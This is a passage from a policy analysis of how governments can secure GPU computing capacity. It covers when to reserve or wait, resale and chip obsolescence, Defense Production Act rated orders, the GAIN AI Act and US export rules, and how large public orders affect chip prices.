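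The other extreme is a ministry that could do the same work through a commercial API. If it fails to get GPUs, it loses only the extra cost of the API, so v can't be higher than the API's price for the same amount of work. Suppose that price is $4 per GPU-hour. Even with a 50 per cent chance of finding no GPUs, the right-hand side is only $1.40, so the ministry should wait.

API prices have recently fallen, which favours such a ministry. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes a sharp fall in token prices to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell 49 per cent between late August and late November, while B200 rents rose 48 per cent. A ministry that leased GPUs in August to protect itself against dearer AI would have avoided the rise in rents, but the tokens it would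 otherwise have bought became cheaper.

The value of a GPU-hour also depends on how many the government already has. In an emergency, the first 1,000 GPUs might run the most urgent work, while the last 1,000 might only speed up reports. Officials should therefore apply the rule to one block of GPUs at a time. It may well be best to reserve a small block now and wait to buy the rest.

### Resale

Now suppose that the government can sell an unused hour for w, after costs. It earns this with probability 1 − p, so the rule becomes:

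r < p[(1 − q)s + qv] + (1 − p)w

Resale can easily change the decision. In the example where waiting was better, with q at 10 per cent, the government should reserve GPUs if the resale price w is more than about $0.87, or 43 per cent of what it paid. If the government lends the GPUs to researchers instead, w is the value of their work.

But a government that reserved GPUs in case of a shortage will have spare hours mainly when prices are low. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of tenants who divided their clusters and sublet them. By December, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers described start-ups that had committed to too much capacity and were quietly looking for others to take it. The discount on SpaceX's 50,000 H200s also suggests that a seller with a large block may have to accept less than the quoted price. It is therefore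 prudent to set w at the price the hours would fetch in a weak market.

Resale can also tempt officials to speculate. If they assume they can always resell for more than they paid, the formula sets no limit on how much to buy. But suppliers can also foresee a shortage, and they charge more when they do. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some companies would pay extra to be sure of access.

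### Inputs that nobody can estimate well

A supplier's quote gives r exactly. An agency can usually estimate p for routine work, such as running a model its staff already use, but not for a pandemic or a war.

Experienced forecasters have mispredicted the later price, s. In October 2025, when one-year H100 prices were at their lowest, Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported a forecast of steep falls. Contract prices rose 38 per cent over the next five months. The following spring, SemiAnalysis judged further rises more likely than falls, which proved correct until November. Tunguz cites a Bank of America projection that demand will exceed supply until 2029, yet JPMorgan expects manufacturers to ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, 43 per cent more than in 2026. Even if both banks are right, prices could fall for a year or more before 2029.

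Lenders have billions of dollars at stake and still find the risk hard to price. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* argues that they lack the tools to do so and that few good rental indexes exist. The firm is promoting its own index in the piece, but the late-November figures support its complaint. A finance ministry is unlikely to price the risk any better. Futures could eventually fix s for budgeting, but not q.

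No public index measures q directly. "Sold out" in SemiAnalysis' table refers to on-demand capacity, so a buyer willing to sign for several years might still have found GPUs. The chance also depends on how many GPUs the government wants, how well connected they must be, and whether the site needs security clearance.

The value of use, v, is probably the hardest to estimate. For a company, an hour of computing is worth roughly the profit it brings. A health agency has no comparable figure for a faster epidemic model, nor does a spy agency for an intercept its analysts would otherwise have missed. Yet the choice between reserving and waiting can depend entirely on v. In the example with q at 10 per cent, the government should wait if an hour is worth $10 and reserve if it is worth more than $23.

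Officials may be unable to say what an hour is worth, but they can still use the rule by asking the agency requesting the GPUs to show that it is worth at least $23. Because that agency has a reason to say yes, they should also ask someone outside it.

### Ageing chips

The rule covers a single hour, but a government that owns a cluster or leases one for several years must also account for its chips becoming obsolete. Nvidia releases a new chip design about every two years, with improved versions in between. A GPU usually still works when its successor arrives, but it becomes obsolete once newer chips do the same work so cheaply that nobody will pay enough to cover the old one's electricity and upkeep.

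Investors and cloud companies disagree about how long GPUs take to become obsolete. Many cloud companies spread the cost of GPUs over six years in their accounts. Financial analysts criticised this in 2025, because a shorter life would mean higher annual costs and lower profits. According to *Mind The GAAP* (2025), Morgan Stanley listed obsolescence among the risks facing Oracle, which was borrowing heavily to build data centres.

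This dispute matters to a public buyer because the hourly cost of owning a GPU depends on how long it lasts. IFP estimates that each installed H100 costs $45,000. If the cluster runs constantly, that comes to about $0.86 per GPU-hour over six years, $1.28 over four, and $1.71 over three. These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because part of the $45,000 pays for a building and power supply that will outlast the chips. Still, if the chips last six years, owning looks much cheaper than any one-year lease in SemiAnalysis' record. If they last only three, owning costs as much as a lease did in October 2025, even before electricity and staff.

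Events in 2026 supported the longer estimates. Some customers renewed H100 leases at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some contracts now run until 2028, when an H100 installed in 2023 would be five years old. Most observers had expected H100 rents to fall as Blackwell chips spread, because Blackwell chips do the same work much more cheaply.

The old chips rose in price mainly because new ones were in short supply. Demand grew quickly, especially for AI agents and for running open-weight models, while a sharp rise in memory prices made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned their projects. AI developers renewed the leases on their old clusters, which kept those GPUs off the market, and some training work was still cheapest to run on H100s. 星島日報 mentions tight credit as another possible cause, which makes sense because a company that can't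 borrow to buy new GPUs has to rent existing ones.

Suppose a B200 does three times as much of a customer's work per hour as an H100. Ignoring other costs, the customer should pay up to a third as much for an hour on an H100. That is about $1.23 at April's B200 price of $3.68, and $2.21 at December's price of $6.62. The H100's value to the customer has risen by 80 per cent because the B200's price has, even though the H100 performs no better than before.

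The same arithmetic can also lower the value of an H100, to only $1 an hour if the next generation does twice as much work as a B200 and costs $6 an hour. A large increase in supply in 2027 could therefore hurt the owners of old chips most. Anthropic's decision to give up 50,000 H200s may be an early sign of this, although one customer's choice is weak evidence. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) warns that manufacturers may deliver more chips than data centres can install. Chips that are not installed would not bring rents down.

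The same article estimates that a cloud company recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months at early December rents, or about 14 months if rents fell by a third. On these figures, a government that has a suitable site and is sure to need GPUs for several years should probably buy them, since buying would become cheaper than renting long before the chips needed replacing, whether they last four years or six. The estimate seems to leave out the cost of the building, so a government without a site would take longer to recover its costs.

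An old chip can have a high market price and still be unsuitable for a particular public task. In 2026, a spy agency could have leased its H100s to a company at a good price if they were outside a classified site, but it would still have had to wait for Grace Blackwell.

Buying in stages reduces the risk of committing everything to one price and one generation of chips. A government that signed for a third of its H100s in late 2023, a third in late 2024 and a third in October 2025 would have agreed to an average of about $2.23 an hour, compared with $2.98 for a single order at the start. But it would have had only a third of the capacity in the first year, so staged buying is better suited to a need that grows gradually than to one that may arrive all at once.

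## Legal priority for public buyers and the effect of export controls

A government that has not reserved enough GPUs may still have legal ways to get them. It can order a supplier to serve it before other customers, or restrict exports in the hope that more chips stay in the country. The United States has both powers over Nvidia and AMD, which are American companies. Most other governments lack these powers over the chip designers, and some now need an American licence before they can receive chips they have already paid for.

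### Rated orders

Title I of the 1950 Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts for materials and services where this promotes the national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Such a contract is called a rated order.

A 2012 executive order delegated this presidential power to departments by type of goods. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reports that Trump changed the arrangement for energy in September 2026. The Commerce Department handles chips and allows a few other agencies, including the Pentagon and the Energy Department, to give their own contracts priority ratings. The NSF, which runs the NAIRR pilot, is not one of them and would probably need another agency to act for it.

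An order can be rated DO or DX. A DO order takes priority over all unrated work, and a DX order, which the government keeps for its most urgent programmes, takes priority over DO orders as well. The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It generally has to accept if it normally sells the item and the buyer meets its usual terms, and it cannot charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. If it cannot deliver on the requested date, it must offer the earliest date it can manage. It cannot refuse or delay a rated order because it has promised the same chips to an unrated customer. The supplier then passes the rating on to its own suppliers, who have to rearrange their work too.

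Suppose Nvidia has promised 100,000 GPUs to various companies for March, and the Energy Department places a rated order for 10,000. Nvidia serves the department first, so the companies receive 90,000 in March and wait for the rest. The department pays the normal price, but the companies bear the cost of the delay, and some may have a finished building with no GPUs to install. They generally cannot recover their losses from Nvidia, because the Act protects a supplier that breaks a contract to comply with a rated order.

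Since Title I covers services, an agency could in principle also rate a contract for GPU-hours with a cloud company. That would give it access to a sold-out cloud even if the other customers' contracts had no interruption clauses. Those customers would lose their capacity with little notice and without the discount that such a clause would have earned them.

The government cannot simply take the chips. The original Act let it requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. A rated order also provides no money, and it would not have given the spy agencies a building with enough power and cooling, though it might have helped to equip one. Gas turbines are so scarce that priority for turbines and transformers could save a public data centre more time than priority for GPUs. Electricity companies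 would be among those waiting longer as a result, so the government should use this power sparingly.

### The Vanderbilt proposal

*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) argues that a president could start a public cloud without waiting for Congress to fund one. The paper comes from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group that wants to reduce the market power of the large cloud companies.

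The plan would use Title III of the Act, which lets the president buy industrial resources "for Government use or resale", with money from the DPA Fund, a standing account at the Treasury. Title I would then let the government put its order ahead of other customers' orders. Dodge suggests an executive order that launches a pilot cloud under an existing department, or one that expands the NAIRR pilot and uses the Act to supply its GPUs. The first users would mainly be government bodies, followed by researchers and members of the public.

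The Fund could pay for a useful cluster, though not a frontier one. Congress added $588 million to it in fiscal 2024. At $30,000 each, the top price Dodge gives for an H100, this would buy 19,600 chips. At IFP's figure of $45,000 per installed chip, it would buy about 13,000, more than twice the capacity of the NAIRR pilot. But the Fund has other uses. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for DPA activities in fiscal 2027, and the Congressional Research Service highlights chemicals, minerals and munitions in that request.

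Title III purchases above $50 million normally need an act of Congress, and $50 million pays for only about 1,100 installed H100s. The president can waive the limit in a national emergency, or by determining that a shortage would "severely impair national defense capability". Dodge notes that presidents often waive it. The plan depends on the waiver, because a president who had to ask Congress for approval could ask for an appropriation instead.

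Whether the Act covers a civilian research cloud depends on what "national defense" means. Since 2003 the statutory definition has included protecting critical infrastructure, which can be "cyber-based", and federal policy lists information technology as a critical sector. Dodge reasons that a president could therefore declare GPUs essential to the national defense and find that a public cloud is necessary because private ones are vulnerable to cyber attack. Dodge also points out that the Pentagon initiated nearly all federal AI spending in 2023, and that the Reagan administration used the Act to support research on machine intelligence.

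These points show that GPUs matter to defence, but Title I requires the contract itself to promote the national defence. A cluster that linguists use to study old manuscripts does not meet that requirement merely because the Pentagon uses the same chips. Title III purchases are supposed to maintain or expand "domestic industrial base capabilities", and buying finished chips from Taiwan does little for American industry. A government lawyer could argue that the cloud is itself the domestic capability.

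Dodge's best precedent is from 2022, when the Biden administration invoked the Act to relieve an infant formula shortage on the ground that it threatened critical infrastructure. A research cloud seems no further removed from military use than infant formula. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reports that the Trump administration turned to the Act in October 2026 to raise fuel output and lower prices. This second case gives Dodge less support, because the Act's definition of national defence expressly includes energy production but does not mention research.

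Congress itself has broadened the definition over the years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. Grabow (2026) objects in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Critics could cite a rated order for a university cluster as another example.

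In practice the order might well survive a legal challenge. Nvidia would receive its normal price and have little reason to sue, and American courts usually defer to the president on what national defence requires. A customer whose delivery was delayed would have more reason to object. The legal case would be much stronger for a cloud that reserved a fixed share of its computing time for cyber defence or for testing models for dangerous abilities. The government could place a rated order for that share of the GPUs and buy the rest in the ordinary way.

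Dodge accepts that the purchases could displace important private uses, and cites a warning collected by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that these might include making life-saving medical equipment. Dodge expects the pressure to ease as new factories open. It eased for a while but returned in early 2026.

### Factories outside American jurisdiction

A rated order has no legal force over TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but it binds Nvidia, which can fill a modest order with chips that TSMC has already delivered or is about to deliver. An order for 10,000 chips, for example, would take less than four hours of the world's output on JPMorgan's forecast for 2027.

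The order would be of little use if a blockade or an earthquake stopped production in Taiwan, because Nvidia would soon have no new chips to reassign. TSMC produced its first Blackwell wafers in Arizona in October 2025, but they still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, which joins each chip to its memory. Most of the memory comes from South Korea. The Pentagon has agreements with South Korea and several other allies on putting American defence orders first, but suppliers' participation is voluntary.

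In that situation, the best targets for a rated order would be clusters already running in the United States. Reassigning chips is much faster than making more, so rated orders are most useful when enough GPUs exist but other customers have claimed them, as in the spring of 2026.

### The Act's status in 2026

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended them to 30 January 2026, and to 30 September 2026 in the annual defence policy law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

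The administration was still using the powers after that date. On 22 October Trump signed a memorandum under the Act to expand petroleum capacity (date from EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026)), and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announces up to $150 million of Title III money for the purpose. Congress had therefore presumably extended the powers again. If it did so in September's stopgap funding law, they expire again on 11 December. The January expiry date also coincided with the end of a stopgap law.

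*Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, an analysis by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that agencies cannot sign new rated contracts or add a rating to an existing contract during a lapse. They can arguably still place orders under a rated framework contract that they signed earlier and that leaves quantities and delivery dates open. An agency that might need GPUs urgently should therefore sign such a contract while the Act is in force. This would be a cheap form of advance reservation, since the agency could commit to buying very little at the start.

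H.R. 7688, a House bill, would extend the Act to 2031 and change both halves of Dodge's plan. It would restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, so an agency could no longer rate a GPU order just because chips were scarce. A determined president could still meet this condition, because presidents can declare national emergencies quite freely.

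The bill would also make buying easier. It would raise the limit on the DPA Fund's uncommitted balance from $750 million to $2 billion, enough for about 44,000 installed H100s, and allow large Title III purchases without an act of Congress. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. A simpler proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would only change the expiry date to 2031.

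### Crisis powers in the EU Chips Act

The EU Chips Act of 2023 lets the European Commission issue priority-rated orders only in a formally declared crisis, whereas the Pentagon rates ordinary contracts every day. The Commission must propose the crisis stage, and the member states' governments must approve it. The shortage must be so severe that critical sectors such as energy, health and transport cannot obtain or repair essential products, so a shortage of GPUs for researchers would not qualify.

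Once the crisis stage begins, the Commission can order certain chip factories to make products for critical sectors before filling other orders. The power applies mainly to factories that received special status or public subsidies under the Act. The Commission has to set a fair price, and the factory is not liable to customers whose orders are delayed as a result. A factory that refuses may have to pay a penalty for each day it fails to comply.

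This power is nearly useless for securing frontier compute, because European factories do not make the leading AI chips. The plant that TSMC and three European partners are building in Dresden is designed to make older types of chips for cars and industrial equipment. The Commission could order the plant to make more of those, but it could not get leading AI chips such as the B200 from it.

The Act also lets the Commission buy on behalf of member states that ask it to. Joint purchasing could get them a better price from Nvidia, but it would not move them ahead of other buyers. If Europe wants priority access to GPUs, it would do better to negotiate it with cloud companies that already have clusters there, using land and permits as bargaining power.

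### The GAIN AI Act

American lawmakers have also tried to give domestic buyers priority over foreign ones. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence policy bill. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to most countries. Exporters would also have had to put American customers first if they wanted to sell to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, or to countries that hosted an embargoed country's military or intelligence facilities.

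The mechanism was a right of first refusal. To sell 20,000 GPUs to a Chinese company, for example, Nvidia would have to publish the price and quantity on a government portal and give Americans at least 15 business days to ask for the chips on the same terms. It could export only what was left. A group of universities could ask for 2,000 of the chips, and the Commerce Department would write rules for combining small requests like this one.

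It would also have to certify that no American was waiting for the same or a comparable chip, that the export would not create a backlog of American orders, and that the foreign buyer was not getting a better deal. Without these certifications, the Commerce Department would have to refuse the licence.

Most of the effect would have come from the ban on backlogs. In a shortage some buyer is nearly always waiting, so the exporter could not have sold to China at all. The right of first refusal would have mattered mainly when there was no backlog, and American buyers would have needed it less then. It might still have helped universities by letting them buy small quantities at the price a large customer had negotiated, but few public bodies can find the money and approve a purchase within three weeks.

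Supporters argued that Americans should not have to wait behind Chinese technology companies. The amendment states that small businesses, start-ups and universities were waiting many months for the latest chips. In *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie added that Nvidia was developing a Blackwell chip for China that was more powerful than the H100.

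Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to drop the measure. The administration wanted American chips to dominate foreign markets, as Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objected that the bill covered old chips that posed no threat to national security. This objection is fair, since one of the bill's tests was a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, which Nvidia's A100 had already exceeded in 2020.

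Nvidia claimed there was no shortage, but one began within months. The supporters' view that exports to China caused shortages was also doubtful, because Americans ran short in the spring of 2026 even though Nvidia could not legally sell its standard Blackwell chips to China. Most of the competition for those chips came from other American companies.

The Senate passed the defence bill, including the amendment, by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version had no equivalent, because a similar proposal there never reached a floor vote. Lawmakers left the measure out of the final bill in December. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* reports that they dropped it after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and members of Congress.

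Some of its ideas soon appeared in a regulation. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, began reviewing applications to sell H200s and weaker chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China also cannot exceed half of those to customers in the United States.

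This is much weaker than GAIN for domestic buyers. The exporter makes its promises to BIS, which can check them, but there is no portal, and a university that wants the chips has no right to buy them.

Banks then turned to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which he got into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the act as a way to write the January rule into law. The act would ban sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months and require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress that sales of less advanced chips did not harm American supply. It creates no right of first refusal either. Congress had not finished the defence bill by the beginning of December 2026.

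### Who gets the chips that China does not

When the United States blocks a chip sale to China, American public bodies benefit only if the chips, or the factory capacity used to make them, become available to other buyers and a public buyer gets them, neither of which is certain.

Chips designed for the Chinese market may have no other buyers. Nvidia made the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with earlier export rules. After the US government restricted it in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for inventory and purchase commitments it could not easily use elsewhere. H200s are different because American companies want them too. TSMC can also switch capacity from Chinese orders to chips for American customers, if there is enough memory and packaging for them.

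Suppose an export ban frees 300,000 GPUs, and buyers divide them in proportion to the computing power they already own. The five largest American technology companies, which own 71 per cent of that power, would get 213,000. All the world's public owners together would get at most 45,000, if their share is as high as 15 per cent. They would probably get fewer, since a public agency may still be waiting for its budget when the chips become available. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act, which suggests that they expected to receive the chips.

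Small public buyers could benefit indirectly if a cloud company used the extra chips to offer more capacity for rent, though it is unclear how much this would lower prices. But an export ban doesn't give an American university money to buy chips or priority in ordering them. To direct the freed chips to public research, Congress would have to reserve a share of them or fund universities to buy them.

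The January rule came with a 25 per cent import duty on certain advanced chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The duty applies to imports that do not help build up the American technology supply chain, most obviously H200s, which must pass through an American laboratory on their way from Taiwan to China. Chips imported for a public cluster in the United States would presumably be exempt.

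### Singapore and the November 2026 rule

For a government outside the United States, export controls can make a reservation of GPU capacity worthless. The current rules date from 19 November 2026, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule that took effect immediately. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions on shipments by remotely using American chips in data centres in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sets out the details.

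The rule restores licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds them for five more: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS cited the risk that buyers there would pass chips on to China. The rule covers Singapore even though it belongs to a group of trusted countries that the GAIN AI Act would have exempted from licences. Singapore's government was reviewing the rule the day after BIS released it to the public, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

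Suppose a public research agency in Singapore ordered 5,000 B200s in August 2026, paid a deposit and expected delivery in February 2027. The sale required no licence when the agency signed. Since 19 November the seller has needed one, because the requirement applies when the chips are exported, whatever the date of the contract. A 30-day clause protects some shipments that were already on their way, but not chips that TSMC had not yet made. BIS may well approve the export, since a government laboratory is unlikely to smuggle chips. If it refuses, or takes six months to decide, the agency is protected only by the refund terms in its contract.

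The agency could avoid the licence by renting. The requirement for the five countries does not apply when the company receiving the chips has its headquarters in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. Amazon or Oracle could therefore bring B200s into Singapore for its data centre there and rent them to the agency. This would be awkward for a government that wanted its own cluster to depend less on American companies. The exemption also means that some of the chips local buyers cannot get will go to large American cloud companies in the same country.

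Switching to another seller does not avoid the problem either. BIS claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and the new rule keeps that claim worldwide. The claim covers even a chip made by TSMC in Taiwan and sold by a Taiwanese server company.

The rule also limits whom the agency can serve. An exporter needs a licence to ship chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s.

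The agency's 5,000 B200s total 180 million units. The agency would reach the threshold if it gave such companies a fifteenth of the cluster, and linked data centres count as one. The control also applies if the operator later changes how the chips are used. The operator of a cluster open to start-ups would have to ask each applicant who ultimately owns it, which is difficult in a city where many Chinese companies run their regional businesses. Governments can normally set access rules after the purchase, but a government that imports American chips has to decide on access for these companies before it orders.

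Supply can therefore stop after payment. The agency is safer after delivery because BIS cannot switch off a machine the agency owns, but BIS can still refuse licences for replacement chips, expansion and some related software. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements as contestable, so the deadline may lead to disputes.

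By contrast, an agency that rents capacity needs no licence to start. But if Washington forbade the service, an American provider would have to end it at once, and the agency would have no hardware to run.

A government can reduce these risks in its contract. The seller should apply for the licence before it receives a large deposit, and most of the payment should fall due when the chips arrive. The government should be able to cancel and get a refund if the licence is refused or delayed, because the chips may be outdated if the licence comes a year late. Ordering spare GPUs with the first shipment costs more at the start, but the spares keep the cluster running if the rules change. A small buyer may not get all of these terms in a sold-out market, because Nvidia has other customers who will pay in advance and need no licence.

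The rule does not require a licence for exports to France, Germany, Japan or South Korea. Their governments can still order American chips much as before, but they cannot assume that this will last through a five-year contract. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. A government that ordered a cluster then could have seen the rules change three times before the cluster opened. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, relaxed the policy on China in January 2026, and formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November, when it also added the five countries.

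Congress may add further conditions. The Senate's defence bill was also due to include the Chip Security Act, which would require businesses to track their AI chips abroad to prevent smuggling, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report on the website of Banks' office. Most operators of civilian clusters could probably accept this. A foreign defence ministry might not want an American company to know where its chips were, and would have to decide whether avoiding that was worth buying slower chips elsewhere.

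## What large government orders do to the chip market

A rated order takes GPUs from one customer and gives them to another. In a shortage, an ordinary order has much the same effect, because the supplier can fill it only by making another customer wait or by raising the price until one drops out. Neither kind of order increases the total number of GPUs in the short term. Over several years, a firm order can increase supply, because the supplier can borrow against it to build more. How much a large public purchase displaces other buyers rather than adding capacity depends mainly on how quickly supply can grow.

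### What limits supply in late 2026

Packaging is probably the tightest step in making AI chips. TSMC's main packaging method is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). In July 2026, Nvidia and its rivals were still short of chips because TSMC lacked capacity for both CoWoS and its most advanced chips (Chen, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, 2026). TSMC plans to raise CoWoS output from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, but AsiaAI.FYI expects packaging to remain a bottleneck through at least 2028 (*TSMC's CoWoS Shortage*, 2026).

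Memory is nearly as scarce. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of memory to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. In September Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned that the shortage could be worse in 2027 than in 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*).

Cheaper parts can also delay production. Broadcom, which helps companies such as Google design their own AI chips, has identified optical components and printed circuit boards as limits, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*.

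The times in this table are rough estimates, apart from TSMC's own plan for CoWoS and IFP's average for transmission lines.

| Bottleneck | Time to expand |
|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | About two years to double |
| Advanced chips and memory | Two to three years for a new factory |
| Optical components and circuit boards | Probably a year or less |
| Data centre buildings | One to two years |
| Electricity | Ten years on average for a new transmission line; less for a site with spare power |

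Packaging and memory limit how many GPUs the industry can make, but the buildings and electricity needed to run them may soon be the tighter limit, since owners in July were still installing about three times as many Grace-Blackwell GPUs as they had in operation. For many public buyers, they already are. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that large cloud companies got Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. A government that takes delivery before it has a site therefore does more harm than an ordinary competitor, because it stores GPUs that another buyer could have had running within weeks.

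### How much an order raises the price

Economists measure how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices with elasticities. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which suppliers increase output when the price rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of demand, written here as a positive number, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. For a small order, the effect on the price is approximately:

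percentage rise in price = percentage rise in demand ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

A large government order raises the price of GPUs until extra production and cutbacks by other buyers are together enough to fill it.

If the elasticity of supply is 0.1 and the elasticity of demand is 0.4, an order that adds 1 per cent to demand raises the price by 2 per cent (1 divided by the sum of the elasticities, 0.5). Suppliers then make 0.2 per cent more GPUs and other buyers take 0.8 per cent fewer, so eight of every ten GPUs the government receives would otherwise have gone to somebody else.

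After a few years, suppliers have had time to build factories. If the elasticity of supply has risen to 2 and that of demand to 1, the same order raises the price by only a third of 1 per cent, and about three in ten of the GPUs ordered would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

No well-established estimate of either elasticity exists for GPUs, so these values are only illustrations. A low figure for demand seems reasonable for most of 2026. In the spring, SemiAnalysis called demand "relatively inelastic (for now)", arguing that if companies gain five to ten times what they spend on AI tools, rents can rise a long way before those companies cut back. Customers were still looking for GPUs after rents had risen by more than a third. The price cuts in November suggest that buyers may have become more sensitive to price since then.

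### Public orders next to Nvidia's sales

Nvidia earned $115.8 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it, or about 93 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, data-centre revenue would come to about $430 billion a year. The spy agencies' $9 billion request equals about eight days of that revenue, and the Pentagon's $29.5 billion AI Arsenal request equals about 25 days.

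Both requests must also cover buildings, power and cooling. The table assumes that half of each budget buys GPUs and that the government spends it within a year. For research, the table uses the average yearly budgets of two programmes: NAIRR, for which the task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years, and the European Union's EuroHPC, whose budget Nagar and Eaves put at about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027.

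| Programme | Budget as a share of a year's data centre sales | Price rise if elasticities sum to 0.5 | Price rise if they sum to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR plan, one year | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| EuroHPC, one year | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| Spy agencies' request | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| AI Arsenal request | 6.9% | 6.9% | 1.7% |

A $5 billion research programme would hardly affect the world price of GPUs. The White House pledged that amount in July 2026 for AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If all of it went on GPUs in a single year, which is very unlikely, the order would equal 1.2 per cent of Nvidia's sales and raise the price by 2.3 per cent on the less favourable assumption.

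The AI Arsenal is large enough to matter, but 6.9 per cent probably overstates its effect. Construction would spread the purchases over several years, and if they took three years, the yearly effect would be about 2.3 per cent. The comparison also counts only Nvidia's sales, leaving out AMD's chips and those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The market is growing fast too. The half of the AI Arsenal that buys GPUs equals 3.4 per cent of Nvidia's sales, and Kerravala reports that Nvidia expects growth of about 75 per cent in its next fiscal year, a rate at which sales rise by 3.4 per cent in about three weeks.

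The formula assumes that the price rises until supply meets demand. In practice, Nvidia tends to let customers wait, so part of the effect would be a longer queue. If Nvidia kept prices fixed and served everyone strictly in turn, the GPUs for the AI Arsenal would delay later buyers by about 12 days, and those for the spy agencies by about four. Such a delay would be expensive for a company whose data center is ready, but would matter little if the data center were still a year from completion.

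Renting at short notice can raise prices more than ordering ahead, because long leases leave only a small part of the world's capacity free at any time. Suppose a public body wants to rent 0.1 per cent of all GPUs, but long contracts already cover 95 per cent of them. Its order is then 2 per cent of what is available, and if supply and demand elasticities sum to 0.5, it raises short-term rents by 4 per cent. A modest emergency rental could therefore hurt start-ups more than a much larger order placed two years ahead.

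### Whether public orders add capacity

Supporters of early purchase can argue that a firm public order gives suppliers confidence to expand. OpenAI, for instance, wrote in a letter to Congress that the government should "secure access today to the compute that it will need tomorrow". Such an order would increase total supply only if suppliers were holding back because they doubted that anyone would buy.

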